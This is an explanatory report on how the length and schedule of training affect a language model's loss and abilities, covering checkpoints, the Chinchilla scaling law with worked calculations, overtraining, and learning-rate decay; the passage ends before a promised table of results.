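# How the length of training changes what an AI model can do

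## What does it mean to stop a model's training early?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. They start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. Training adjusts the parameters, which takes weeks or months for a large model. The model gains ability along the way, so a copy saved early in training differs from one saved late. How much it differs depends partly on what "early" means, and people use the word for quite different situations.

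### What happens in a training step

Training goes in steps. In each step, the computer runs the model over a batch of text and compares its probabilities with the tokens that really followed. The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the batch, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Some researchers quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. The computer then works out which way a small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and moves all the parameters a little in that direction, with the learning rate setting the size of the move. The next step does the same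 with a new batch.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published unusually full records of this process in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters. Its first training stage ran for 450,000 steps of 33.6 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 4,500 steps and stayed there, apart from a short restart midway. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, in a phase called decay, cooldown or annealing, but the K2 Team put most of this off until the next stage. About every 250 steps, the system saved a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, mainly so that the team could return to an earlier point if something broke. Checkpoints also let researchers test what a model could do earlier in its training.

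### The stages of training

A finished assistant has gone through several phases of training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes each phase as starting from the previous phase's final parameters, usually with less data and on a narrower subject.

Pretraining is the first stage and normally by far the longest. The model predicts the next token across a huge amount of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and picks up most of its knowledge this way. Many developers now add mid-training, which has the same objective but uses more carefully chosen text and often longer documents. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage, while the length of text it could handle at once grew from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

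Post-training then turns the model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are either requests paired with good answers or records of an agent doing a job. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by typing commands into a terminal.) In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without a demonstration to copy, a checking program or another model scores the result, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning commonly comes first, but the order can vary. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first on its largest model and finished with fine-tuning.

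### Three meanings of "stopped earlier"

The checkpoint of the largest K2-Horizon model at 3.4 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 steps in, is a snapshot, a copy saved partway through a run that its developers planned to continue. If they had planned from the start to stop at 3.4 trillion tokens, they would have produced a different model. That would be a finished run, which completes its whole schedule, including the decay of the learning rate. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) warn in *EvoLM* that a snapshot's scores can understate what a model could achieve with that much training, because the learning rate has not yet come down. They therefore trained more than a hundred small models from scratch, each to the end of its own schedule, instead of taking snapshots from one long run.

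Other settings also depend on the planned length of training. The K2 Team's recipe includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters towards zero, and the team sets the strength of this decay partly by the planned number of steps. A short run trained to completion therefore differs from the first part of a longer run.

A model can also be "earlier" because it has missed a stage. It may have finished pretraining but not gone through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The K2 Team tested its largest model at several points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent must carry out in a live computer terminal. The model passed 37.8% of attempts after mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning, and 70.2% at release, after fine-tuning had been added. That is a very large gain for stages that took about 13 days, but some of it came from familiarity with the test's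 conventions rather than better problem-solving. The fine-tuning data included sessions in the same testing software, and the number of responses that the software rejected for bad formatting fell from 3.26 per attempt after reinforcement learning to 0.11 at release.

Training can also skip a middle stage but keep the later ones. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares versions of two Nemotron models with and without mid-training, followed by identical fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must repair real faults in software projects, the smaller model scored 60.7% without mid-training and 64.5% with 500 billion tokens of it. The larger model gained less, scoring 72.9% without mid-training and 74.3% with 280 billion tokens. Qi and colleagues found a far bigger effect in a model with one billion parameters. After fine-tuning, it solved 6% of a set of school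 arithmetic problems without a mathematics-heavy middle stage and 21% with the best version of that stage.

Skipping a stage can also make later stages less effective. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning made the one-billion-parameter model worse on some measures without the middle stage, and its benefit grew as the middle stage got longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a study called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training. But Qwen and Llama come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the experiments on the single small model are better evidence.

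Comparing two finished runs of different lengths shows the effect of the extra training. Comparing a snapshot with the final model from the same run shows that effect combined with the effect of the snapshot being unfinished. A model that missed a stage mostly shows what that stage teaches.

### Days, tokens and compute

"Longer" is ambiguous as well. It can refer to calendar time, to the number of tokens or steps, or to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent. For a language model the usual estimate is

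training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model predicts and about four more when the computer works out the corrections.

Two models of the same size can train for the same number of days, yet one can get twice as much training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, on 1,000 H100 chips, a type of Nvidia processor. If each chip sustains 585 trillion operations per second, the rate the ZGCM Team reports for its own pretraining in *ZGCM-1* (2026), the run performs about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train on about 7.6 trillion tokens. With 2,000 chips working just as efficiently, the same 90 days would allow about 9.1 × 10²⁴ operations and 15.2 trillion tokens.

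Real projects change their hardware midway. The first part of pretraining for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 9.5 days on 512 chips, and the rest took 35 days on 1,024. After the release, the developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. Those 21 days used about 113,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), slightly fewer than the first 9.5 days of pretraining. The mismatch between time and compute is larger still in *EngGPT2* (2026), where post-training lasted around ten days but used well under 1% of the project's total compute.

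GPU-hours are a better guide than days. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a run of about 21 days on 320 chips, or 161,000 GPU-hours, for 1.2 trillion tokens. But chips differ, and some engineers use them more efficiently than others. The EngGPT2 developers measured about 66 trillion operations per second per chip in pretraining, a ninth of the ZGCM-1 figure. Calendar time also includes discarded work. The K2 Team's system once restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times because the loss kept spiking just after it.

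Tokens and compute can also give conflicting measures of training length when models differ in size. Here are the pretraining runs of two K2-Horizon models. The larger is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the compute estimate counts only those active parameters.

| | 7B model | 375B model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,100,000 | 450,000 |
| Tokens | 21.9 trillion | 15.1 trillion |
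| Active parameters | 6.9 billion | 23.6 billion |
| Estimated compute | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The small model was trained for more steps and on more text than the larger one, but with less than half the compute. These measures agree when two models have the same size and design, at least in pretraining, because training on twice as many tokens takes twice as much compute.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must split it between model size and training tokens. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and Qi and colleagues take it to be about 20 tokens per parameter. Training beyond that ratio is called overtraining, which does not imply that the model gets worse. Developers do it on purpose, because a small model trained on many tokens is cheaper to run than a large one trained on few. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*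 (2026) puts recent commercial models at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter, and the 7B model in the table received more than 3,000.

### How to measure what a model can do

Loss is the most direct measure of progress in pretraining, and it changes smoothly enough for researchers to fit formulas to it. However, losses are comparable only when measured on the same text. Halfway through pretraining, the K2 Team switched its largest model to a new mixture of data. The loss averaged 0.88 just before the switch and was 1.10 just after. At the end of pretraining, when the model had received more than twice as much training, the loss was still 0.98. Because the new mixture was different text, the higher loss is not evidence that the model was weaker.

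A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a way to mark the answers, and accuracy is the share that the model gets right. Accuracy is closer to what people mean by ability, but a single measurement can be misleading. During mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint and had recovered by the next. The loss did not jump to match. Anyone who had stopped the run at that checkpoint would have badly misjudged the effect of that much training.

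Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the number of attempts matters. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k answers contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

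where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 50 correct answers out of 200, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows why the obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰, is not quite right: on average it comes out too low.

The two measures can differ widely for the same model. One fine-tuned model that Qi and colleagues tested solved 14% of mathematics problems with its single most likely answer and 36% when it had sixteen tries. A low pass@1 can therefore mean that the model cannot solve a problem, or that it can but rarely does. More training may change one of these without changing the other.

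Researchers also evaluate agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. By early 2026, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, according to the second International AI Safety Report, as reproduced in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). The result depends heavily on the required success rate, and the same model's measured task length is much longer if half of all attempts may fail.

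### What "built the same way" holds fixed

Finding out what extra training does requires comparing models that differ only in how long they were trained. They must have the same architecture (the design of the network), size, data and training method.

A model that trains longer sees more text, unless it repeats some, so "the same data" can only mean text from the same sources in the same proportions. "The same method" means the same recipe, adjusted for the length of each run, because two finished runs of different length reach their decay at different points and so can't have identical settings at every step.

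Real checkpoints often fail this test. The data mixture for the largest K2-Horizon model changed after 7 trillion tokens and again in mid-training. Checkpoints from 5 trillion and 15 trillion tokens have the same architecture and size, but the later one was also trained on a different mix of text, with more web pages and less source code. Some of the difference between them may come from that change.

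## How much does a model's prediction improve with more training?

More training lowers a language model's loss, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The slowdown is regular enough for researchers to describe it with a formula. The best-known one, usually called the Chinchilla law, comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to find the split between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla.

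### The three terms of the Chinchilla law

The law gives the final loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The other five letters are constants, which researchers find by fitting the formula to the losses of real training runs.

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. Many words could reasonably follow "she moved to", and no amount of training reveals which one the writer chose.

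The term A/Nᵃ is the error due to the model's limited size. Even a perfectly trained model with N parameters predicts worse than the ideal, because it cannot represent every pattern in the text. Making the model bigger reduces this term, but training it longer does not.

B/Dᵇ is the part of the prediction error that comes from limited training, since the model has seen only a sample of the text and has taken a finite number of steps. It is the only term that changes when a developer trains the same model for longer, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. Hoffmann and colleagues note that b cannot exceed one half for this kind of step-by-step training, and their fitted value is well below that.

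The Chinchilla form adds separate terms for model size and training tokens, so it predicts that halving the number of tokens raises the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount, which is a simplification. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which size and training length interact. On one collection of runs, this law had less than half the error of the Chinchilla form when predicting runs with more tokens than those used to fit it. At the furthest extrapolations, though, the two laws were about equally accurate.

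### The constants, and why there are two sets

Calculating with the law requires choosing between the original constants and a later correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit using data recovered from a chart in the original paper. The chart showed each run as a dot, whose position gave the model's size and compute and whose colour gave the loss. They extracted the dots from the chart file and kept 240 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. In the table, the numbers in brackets are standard errors.

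| Constant | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| b | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Part of the disagreement comes from rounding. Printing b as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, because D is so large. The unrounded values are in comments in the original paper's source file. The rest of the disagreement arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop before it reached the best values. One of the lead authors later confirmed this.

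There is a good reason to prefer the replication. With compute fixed at 6 × N × D, calculus gives the lowest loss where

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.

At that point, one per cent more parameters and one per cent more tokens help equally. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two sides are 0.0283 and 0.0275 with the replication's constants, so its split was very close to the best. With the unrounded original constants, they are 0.0289 and 0.0405, so a smaller model trained on more text would have been better. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the original constants imply a best ratio of roughly 70 tokens per parameter. The original team's two other methods gave about 20, which is the ratio they used for Chinchilla, and the replication's constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds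 the same ratio with three different ways of counting the models' parameters.

The constants are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that used very little text for the size of the model. Including them raised B from 2,085 to 12,530 and b from 0.366 to 0.452. The two changes partly cancel, since a larger B raises the third term and a larger b lowers it.

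The constants also depend on the training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the same formula to models trained on Cosmopedia, a synthetic dataset, and gets 1.367 for E and 0.874 for b. The Chinchilla constants therefore describe models trained roughly as DeepMind trained its own, though the formula's general shape applies to other models much better than these constants do.

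### A 70-billion-parameter model on less text

Take a model of Chinchilla's size, trained on all 1.4 trillion tokens. With the replication's constants, the terms are

- size: 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 0.0815
- training: 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.0752

and the loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974.

Now suppose the developer had planned a run half as long, with 700 billion tokens. The first two terms stay the same. The third grows by a factor of 2^0.3658, or 1.29, to 0.0969, and the loss rises to 1.996. With a tenth of the original tokens, 140 billion, the third term grows by a factor of 2.32 to 0.1746, and the loss rises to 2.073.

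The full run ends at a perplexity of 7.20, the half-length run at 7.36, and the short run at 7.95. Halving the training therefore makes the model about 2% more uncertain about the next token, and cutting it to a tenth makes it about 10% more uncertain.

One way to judge these differences is to find the smaller, fully trained model that predicts equally well. A model trained on all 1.4 trillion tokens matches the half-trained model when its size term is 0.0815 + 0.0217 = 0.1032, where 0.0217 is the loss that halving the tokens added. Solving 482.01 / N^0.3478 = 0.1032 gives N = 35.5 billion. So the half-trained 70-billion-parameter model predicts text about as well as a fully trained model half its size. The same calculation for the model trained on a tenth of the text gives 7.1 billion, about a tenth of its size.

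The original constants make the penalty for less training heavier:

| | Replication | Original, unrounded | Original, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.937 |
| Loss after 0.7 trillion | 1.996 | 1.952 | 1.972 |
| Loss after 0.14 trillion | 2.073 | 2.053 | 2.084 |
| Fully trained equal of the half-trained model | 35.5 billion | 28.0 billion | 25.0 billion |
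| Fully trained equal of the one with a tenth | 7.1 billion | 4.4 billion | 3.5 billion |

The 25 billion parameter figure comes partly from rounding, and the original fit implies 28 billion. Restoring the five omitted runs raises the replication's estimate from 35.5 billion to about 44 billion. "About half the size" is a fair summary of the best estimate, but the evidence doesn't determine the size to within a few billion parameters.

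Halving Chinchilla's training text worsens its predictions about as much as halving its parameters, because Chinchilla is at the point where adding parameters and adding text are equally worthwhile. The effects would differ for a model far from that point. For example, a model already trained on an enormous amount of text for its size would lose much less from halving its training text than from halving its parameters.

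A difference of two hundredths in loss may matter. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, and used about as much compute as Chinchilla. Using the replication's constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.000, which is 0.026 above Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. The two models also differed in their optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes) and slightly in their data, so the difference in loss may not explain the whole gap in scores.

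### Why ratios of tokens matter

Doubling the number of training tokens always cuts the third term by about 22%, whatever the starting number. For the 70-billion-parameter model, going from 350 to 700 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.028, from 700 billion to 1.4 trillion by 0.022, and from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion by 0.017. The gains shrink slowly, but each doubling needs twice as much new text as the one before.

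Additional text lowers a model's loss less the more text the model has already trained on. The 700 billion tokens that take this model from 0.7 to 1.4 trillion lower its loss by 0.022, and the next 700 billion lower it by 0.010. If the model had already trained on 14 trillion tokens, another 700 billion would lower it by less than 0.001. The effect of an extra month of training therefore depends heavily on how much training came before it. The effect would be worth measuring if the month doubled the total, but would probably be hard to detect if it added 5%.

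Even with unlimited text, the 70-billion-parameter model could not get its loss below 1.899, the sum of the first two terms. At 1.4 trillion tokens, its loss is already within 0.075 of that limit.

### Training small models far past the optimum

Around 2020, developers mostly trained models on too little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, compared with the recommended 20. Many developers now use far more than 20. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, and Google trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion, about 860 per parameter.

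Smaller models trained for longer take less compute to run, and the scaling law can be used to estimate how much use it takes to offset the extra training. Suppose a developer wants a model with 35 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss of 1.974. With the replication's constants, this takes about 3.6 trillion training tokens and 30% more training compute than Chinchilla. The resulting model needs half as much compute to run, which offsets the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A popular service could process that many.

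A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains for longer, but each further reduction in size takes more additional compute. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip company Cerebras, estimated that a model trained on 234 tokens per parameter can be 62% smaller than the compute-optimal model with the same loss, but uses 67% more compute. Doubling the compute again would shrink the model by only about another 11%. Eventually the model is so small that its size alone keeps it from reaching the target loss, however much data it trains on. In the Chinchilla example, no model below about 10.7 billion parameters could reach a loss of 1.974.

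Overtraining can be worthwhile even when ordinary serving costs are not a concern. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* considers models that attempt each problem many times. A smaller model can make more attempts for the same money, which favours training a small model for a long time.

All this assumes that the law still holds far from 20 tokens per parameter. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. To make a prediction, they fitted the law to just five of the small runs. Four of these used models with 11 million to 411 million parameters and the usual ratio of 20. The fifth trained the smallest model again at 320 tokens per parameter. Together,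 the five runs took about 100 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip.

They used five small models to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. That run used 640 tokens per parameter, which made it 32 times overtrained, and needed 300 times as much compute as the five small ones put together. The prediction was accurate. It was a more demanding test of extrapolation in model size than in tokens per parameter, because the only overtrained model in the fit was more than a hundred times smaller than the target but was trained on 320 tokens per parameter, half the target's ratio.

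Gadre and colleagues also explain why the law should extrapolate. They assume that a and b are equal, which is nearly true in the replication, and rewrite the law in terms of training compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

L = E + (A′ × M^(a/2) + B′ / M^(a/2)) / C^(a/2)

Here A′ and B′ are A and B multiplied by 6^(a/2). The ratio M appears only inside the bracket, so overtraining raises the curve of loss against compute without changing how fast the curve falls. Their experiments followed this pattern, with the part of the loss above E forming nearly parallel lines on logarithmic axes for models with different ratios.

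The formula also shows that developers can overtrain a model considerably before its loss rises much. If a is 0.36, roughly the replication's value, a model trained at twice the best ratio ends with less than 1% more loss above E than the best model trained with the same compute. At 32 times the best ratio, it ends with about 20% more.

These experiments did not reach the ratios that some developers now use. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model trained at more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, about five times the highest ratio in the experiments. The experiments also did not overtrain any model above 1.4 billion parameters to that highest ratio, and Gadre and colleagues tuned their settings only at 20 tokens per parameter. The law cannot describe harm from overtraining, if there is any, because its third term can only shrink.

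### Do models of all sizes follow the same curve?

The Chinchilla law gives a model's loss at the end of a training run. Researchers have recently studied whether the loss follows the same path to that point in small and large models. If it does, models of every size have made similar progress when they are a tenth or half of the way through training.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained models with 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves and the contents of small images. They gave each model the compute-optimal amount of training. They subtracted the irreducible loss, E, from each loss curve, divided the result by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves fell on top of one another, which they call scaling collapse. When the learning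 rate decayed towards the end of training, the rescaled curves of different-sized models differed less than the curves from two runs of the same model with different random starting points.

The Chinchilla law helps to explain this. At the compute-optimal point, the training term is always a/b times the size term, whatever the model's size. With a constant learning rate, the loss above E after a fraction x of the training, divided by its final value, is then

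(r / xᵇ + 1) / (r + 1), where r = a/b.

The formula no longer depends on the model's size. With the replication's constants, it gives 1.14 at x = 0.5 and 1.64 at x = 0.1. Applied to finished runs, this means any model trained on half its compute-optimal tokens should end with about 14% more loss above E, and any model trained on a tenth should end with about 64% more. The 70-billion-parameter example is close to this, at 14% and 63%. But nobody has checked those percentages on a frontier model, and Qiu and colleagues describe their own small experiments as a proof of concept.

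Bergsma and colleagues tested the idea on language models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They also found a common curve, but only when the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same fraction of the run over which the optimizer effectively averages its updates. Meta's Llama-2 models do not share a curve, because their tokens per parameter and their averaging both vary with size. With more tokens per parameter, the loss falls faster at the start of the run and then stays nearly flat for longer. A heavily overtrained model has therefore made more of its progress by the halfway point than a model trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

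The match was not perfect even under these conditions. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' loss on the training text fell more than predicted late in training. Their loss on text kept out of training stayed on the predicted curve, so the extra improvement apparently did not carry over to new text.

Still, the common curve was useful. In one run with 1.8 billion parameters, the raw loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. By comparing the run's curve with that of a 500-million-parameter model, the team traced the fault to about 60% of the way through training, when the job had restarted on different hardware settings and triggered a numerical error. They could also estimate a run's final loss from its early part, which let them pick a near-best weight decay setting after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model.

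However, loss curves can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to progress. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares models with different designs and optimizers, trained on the same text in the same order. Their curves rise and fall together from step to step, mostly because some batches are harder to predict than others. The difference in difficulty between neighbouring batches was about 50 times larger than the effect of one update. Researchers therefore have to average over many steps, or test every checkpoint on the same text, to see improvement from training.

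*Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses one formula to fit the entire loss curves of models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with an average error below 2%. That is accurate enough to describe a curve, but errors of that size could easily hide the effect of doubling a large model's training. For a loss near 2, a 2% error is 0.04, almost twice the 0.022 difference between the full and half-length runs of the 70-billion-parameter model.

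### The law describes finished runs

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to the final losses of training runs in which the learning rate fell on a schedule matched to the run's length. In an earlier study, from 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and treated snapshots taken partway through training as finished runs, which made short training look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues cite this as one reason Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text.

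Newer laws therefore include the schedule, as *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes. In the Chinchilla example, the loss of 1.996 is for a model whose developers planned from the start to stop at 700 billion tokens. A snapshot taken at that point in the full run would have a higher loss.

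## Is a snapshot from a long run as good as a model trained to finish there?

A snapshot from a long run is usually worse than a model trained to finish at that point, because the learning rate was still high when the developers saved it. A high learning rate moves the parameters quickly towards better values but also keeps them jumping around those values. When developers lower the rate at the end of a run, the parameters settle and the loss drops sharply. The snapshot misses this drop, but a short stretch of extra training while lowering the rate can produce it.

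### Why the parameters need to settle

Each batch is a small sample of text, so the correction that the computer works out from it is partly random. Take a single parameter w whose loss is ½hw² above the minimum. This is a bowl with the best value at w = 0. Let σ² be the variance of the random error in each correction. After many steps at a constant learning rate η, the parameter stops getting closer to 0 and jumps around it. Its average loss above the minimum is then

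ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)),

or about ησ²/4 when ηh is small. Halving the learning rate roughly halves this excess, while more training at the same rate does not reduce it at all. But a low rate has a cost. If the loss also slopes gently downwards along some other parameter, that parameter moves a distance proportional to η in each step, so halving the rate doubles the time it needs.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, argue that a language model's loss is shaped like a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the floor. In this picture, a model trained at a high learning rate moves quickly downstream while bouncing between the hillsides. Its loss is the height of the river plus its own height above the river. Decaying the learning rate removes most of the model's height above the river.

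To test the river-valley picture, they blended the parameters of two checkpoints in different proportions and measured the loss of each blend. Between two checkpoints from the constant-rate part of a run, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between opposite sides of a valley. Between two checkpoints from the decay, the loss fell steadily. Their theorems assume the valley, though, and they derive it only for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before. There, words with one plausible continuation, such as those that complete a fact, shape the river, and words with many plausible continuations shape the hillsides. If real models work the same way, which is still a conjecture, a snapshot has learned most of the facts that a finished model has but is weaker at weighing alternatives.

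### Cosine schedules and short decays

For years most developers lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. In its usual form, the rate at step t of a run of T steps is

η(t) = η_max × (0.55 + 0.45 cos(πt/T)).

The learning rate starts at its maximum, η_max, and ends at 10% of it. Halfway through, the rate is still 55% of the maximum, so a snapshot taken then has gone through only part of the decay. The formula includes T, the length of the run, so the developer has to choose it before training starts. Continuing past the end is also awkward, because the rate is by then too low for much further progress, and raising it again makes the loss jump and recover slowly.

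The alternative is to hold the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and lower it only at the end. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) compared the two schedules on a model with 210 million parameters, trying several maximum rates for each. With a linear decay over the last 20% of steps, the constant schedule matched the best cosine schedule almost exactly at several run lengths. In a model with 124 million parameters, the constant schedule began to outperform cosine when the decay took up somewhere between 10% and 20% of the steps, and much longer decays added little. In a longer run of 200,000 steps, a decay of only 10,000 steps (5%) nearly matched cosine.

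The two schedules also gave similar benchmark scores. A model with one billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.26 with a cosine schedule and 46.20 with a constant learning rate followed by linear decay. A model with 8 billion parameters was trained on only 12 billion tokens, which is too few to show whether the same holds for large models.

### Finishing a snapshot afterwards

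A developer can finish any snapshot from a run with a constant learning rate using little extra compute. To get the equivalent of a 40-billion-token run with a 20% decay, the developer takes the snapshot at 32 billion tokens and lowers the learning rate over the next 8 billion. The main run meanwhile continues at the high rate.

Hägele and colleagues estimated how much computation sharing one long run would have saved in the experiments behind the Chinchilla law. If DeepMind trained each model size to 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter, four separate runs would need 70 tokens per parameter in total. One shared run would need 22.5 at the constant rate, and four decays, each 10% of its run's length, would add 7. The total of 29.5 is 42% of the tokens needed for separate runs. Their estimate in operations gives the same share, 2.36 × 10²³ instead of 5.59 × 10²³.

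The developer can also continue training from a decayed copy. Wen and colleagues resumed training directly from decayed checkpoints at the high constant rate, using models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and stopping points at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. The resulting models were about as good as those from separate cosine runs tuned for each length, and better than those resumed from the last checkpoint before the decay. The researchers think raising the rate again harms a cosine run because it has spent a long time at low rates, which their schedule avoids.

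### Formulas that include the schedule

Two later laws extend the Chinchilla law to every step of a run, for any reasonable schedule. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, write the loss as

L = L₀ + A/S₁ᵅ − C × S₂.

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far and replaces the number of tokens. S₂ measures how much decay the run has had. L₀, A, C and α are constants, and one or two training curves are enough to fit them.

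Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, keep the first two terms and replace the third with a more detailed one. They find that decay lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the fall in the learning rate, as in the bowl example. The full law also accounts for the steps the loss takes to respond when the rate drops suddenly. After fitting the law to at most three runs, they could predict the loss curves of schedules not used in the fit.

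These laws also explain why a short decay is enough. A finished run of T steps whose rate falls linearly to zero over the last 20% has a learning-rate sum 90% as large as that of a snapshot after T steps at a constant rate. If α is about 0.37, close to the Chinchilla exponent for tokens, this makes the second term 4% larger, but the finished run gets almost the full reduction in loss from decay. A decay spread over the entire run would halve the sum and make the term 29% larger, while a decay of a few steps would leave the loss no time to fall. When Luo and colleagues searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, they found a long constant phase followed by a decay. This schedule beat cosine when they trained a model with 400 million parameters.

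Their law assumes new text at every step and a learning rate that never rises after the warm-up, so it would not cover runs where developers repeat text or switch to better text during the decay, as many do.

### How large is the penalty?

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares models trained on the same number of tokens with and without learning rate decay. Without decay, the loss was 0.071 higher for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.127 higher for one with 8 billion. When the smaller model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the difference was 0.048.

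Those numbers are large compared with the effect of training length. With the replication's constants, the Chinchilla law implies that halving the 2 trillion tokens would add only 0.019 to the smaller model's loss. The gap between a snapshot at one trillion tokens and the finished model at 2 trillion would therefore be about 0.067, with roughly 70% of it due to the missing decay. The estimate is rough because it combines constants from DeepMind's text with a penalty measured on other text, and assumes that the penalty is the same at one trillion tokens as at two.

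The answer is less clear on benchmarks. In EvoLM, Qi and colleagues directly tested whether they had needed to finish every run or could have used snapshots instead. Their models have 1 billion or 4 billion parameters and were pretrained on up to 320 billion tokens of educational web text.

The researchers pretrained models on full schedules of 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, and took snapshots at the same two points in a 160-billion-token run. The table's general score is the average accuracy on six tests of science and common sense. They then fine-tuned each model once on 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. All figures are percentages.

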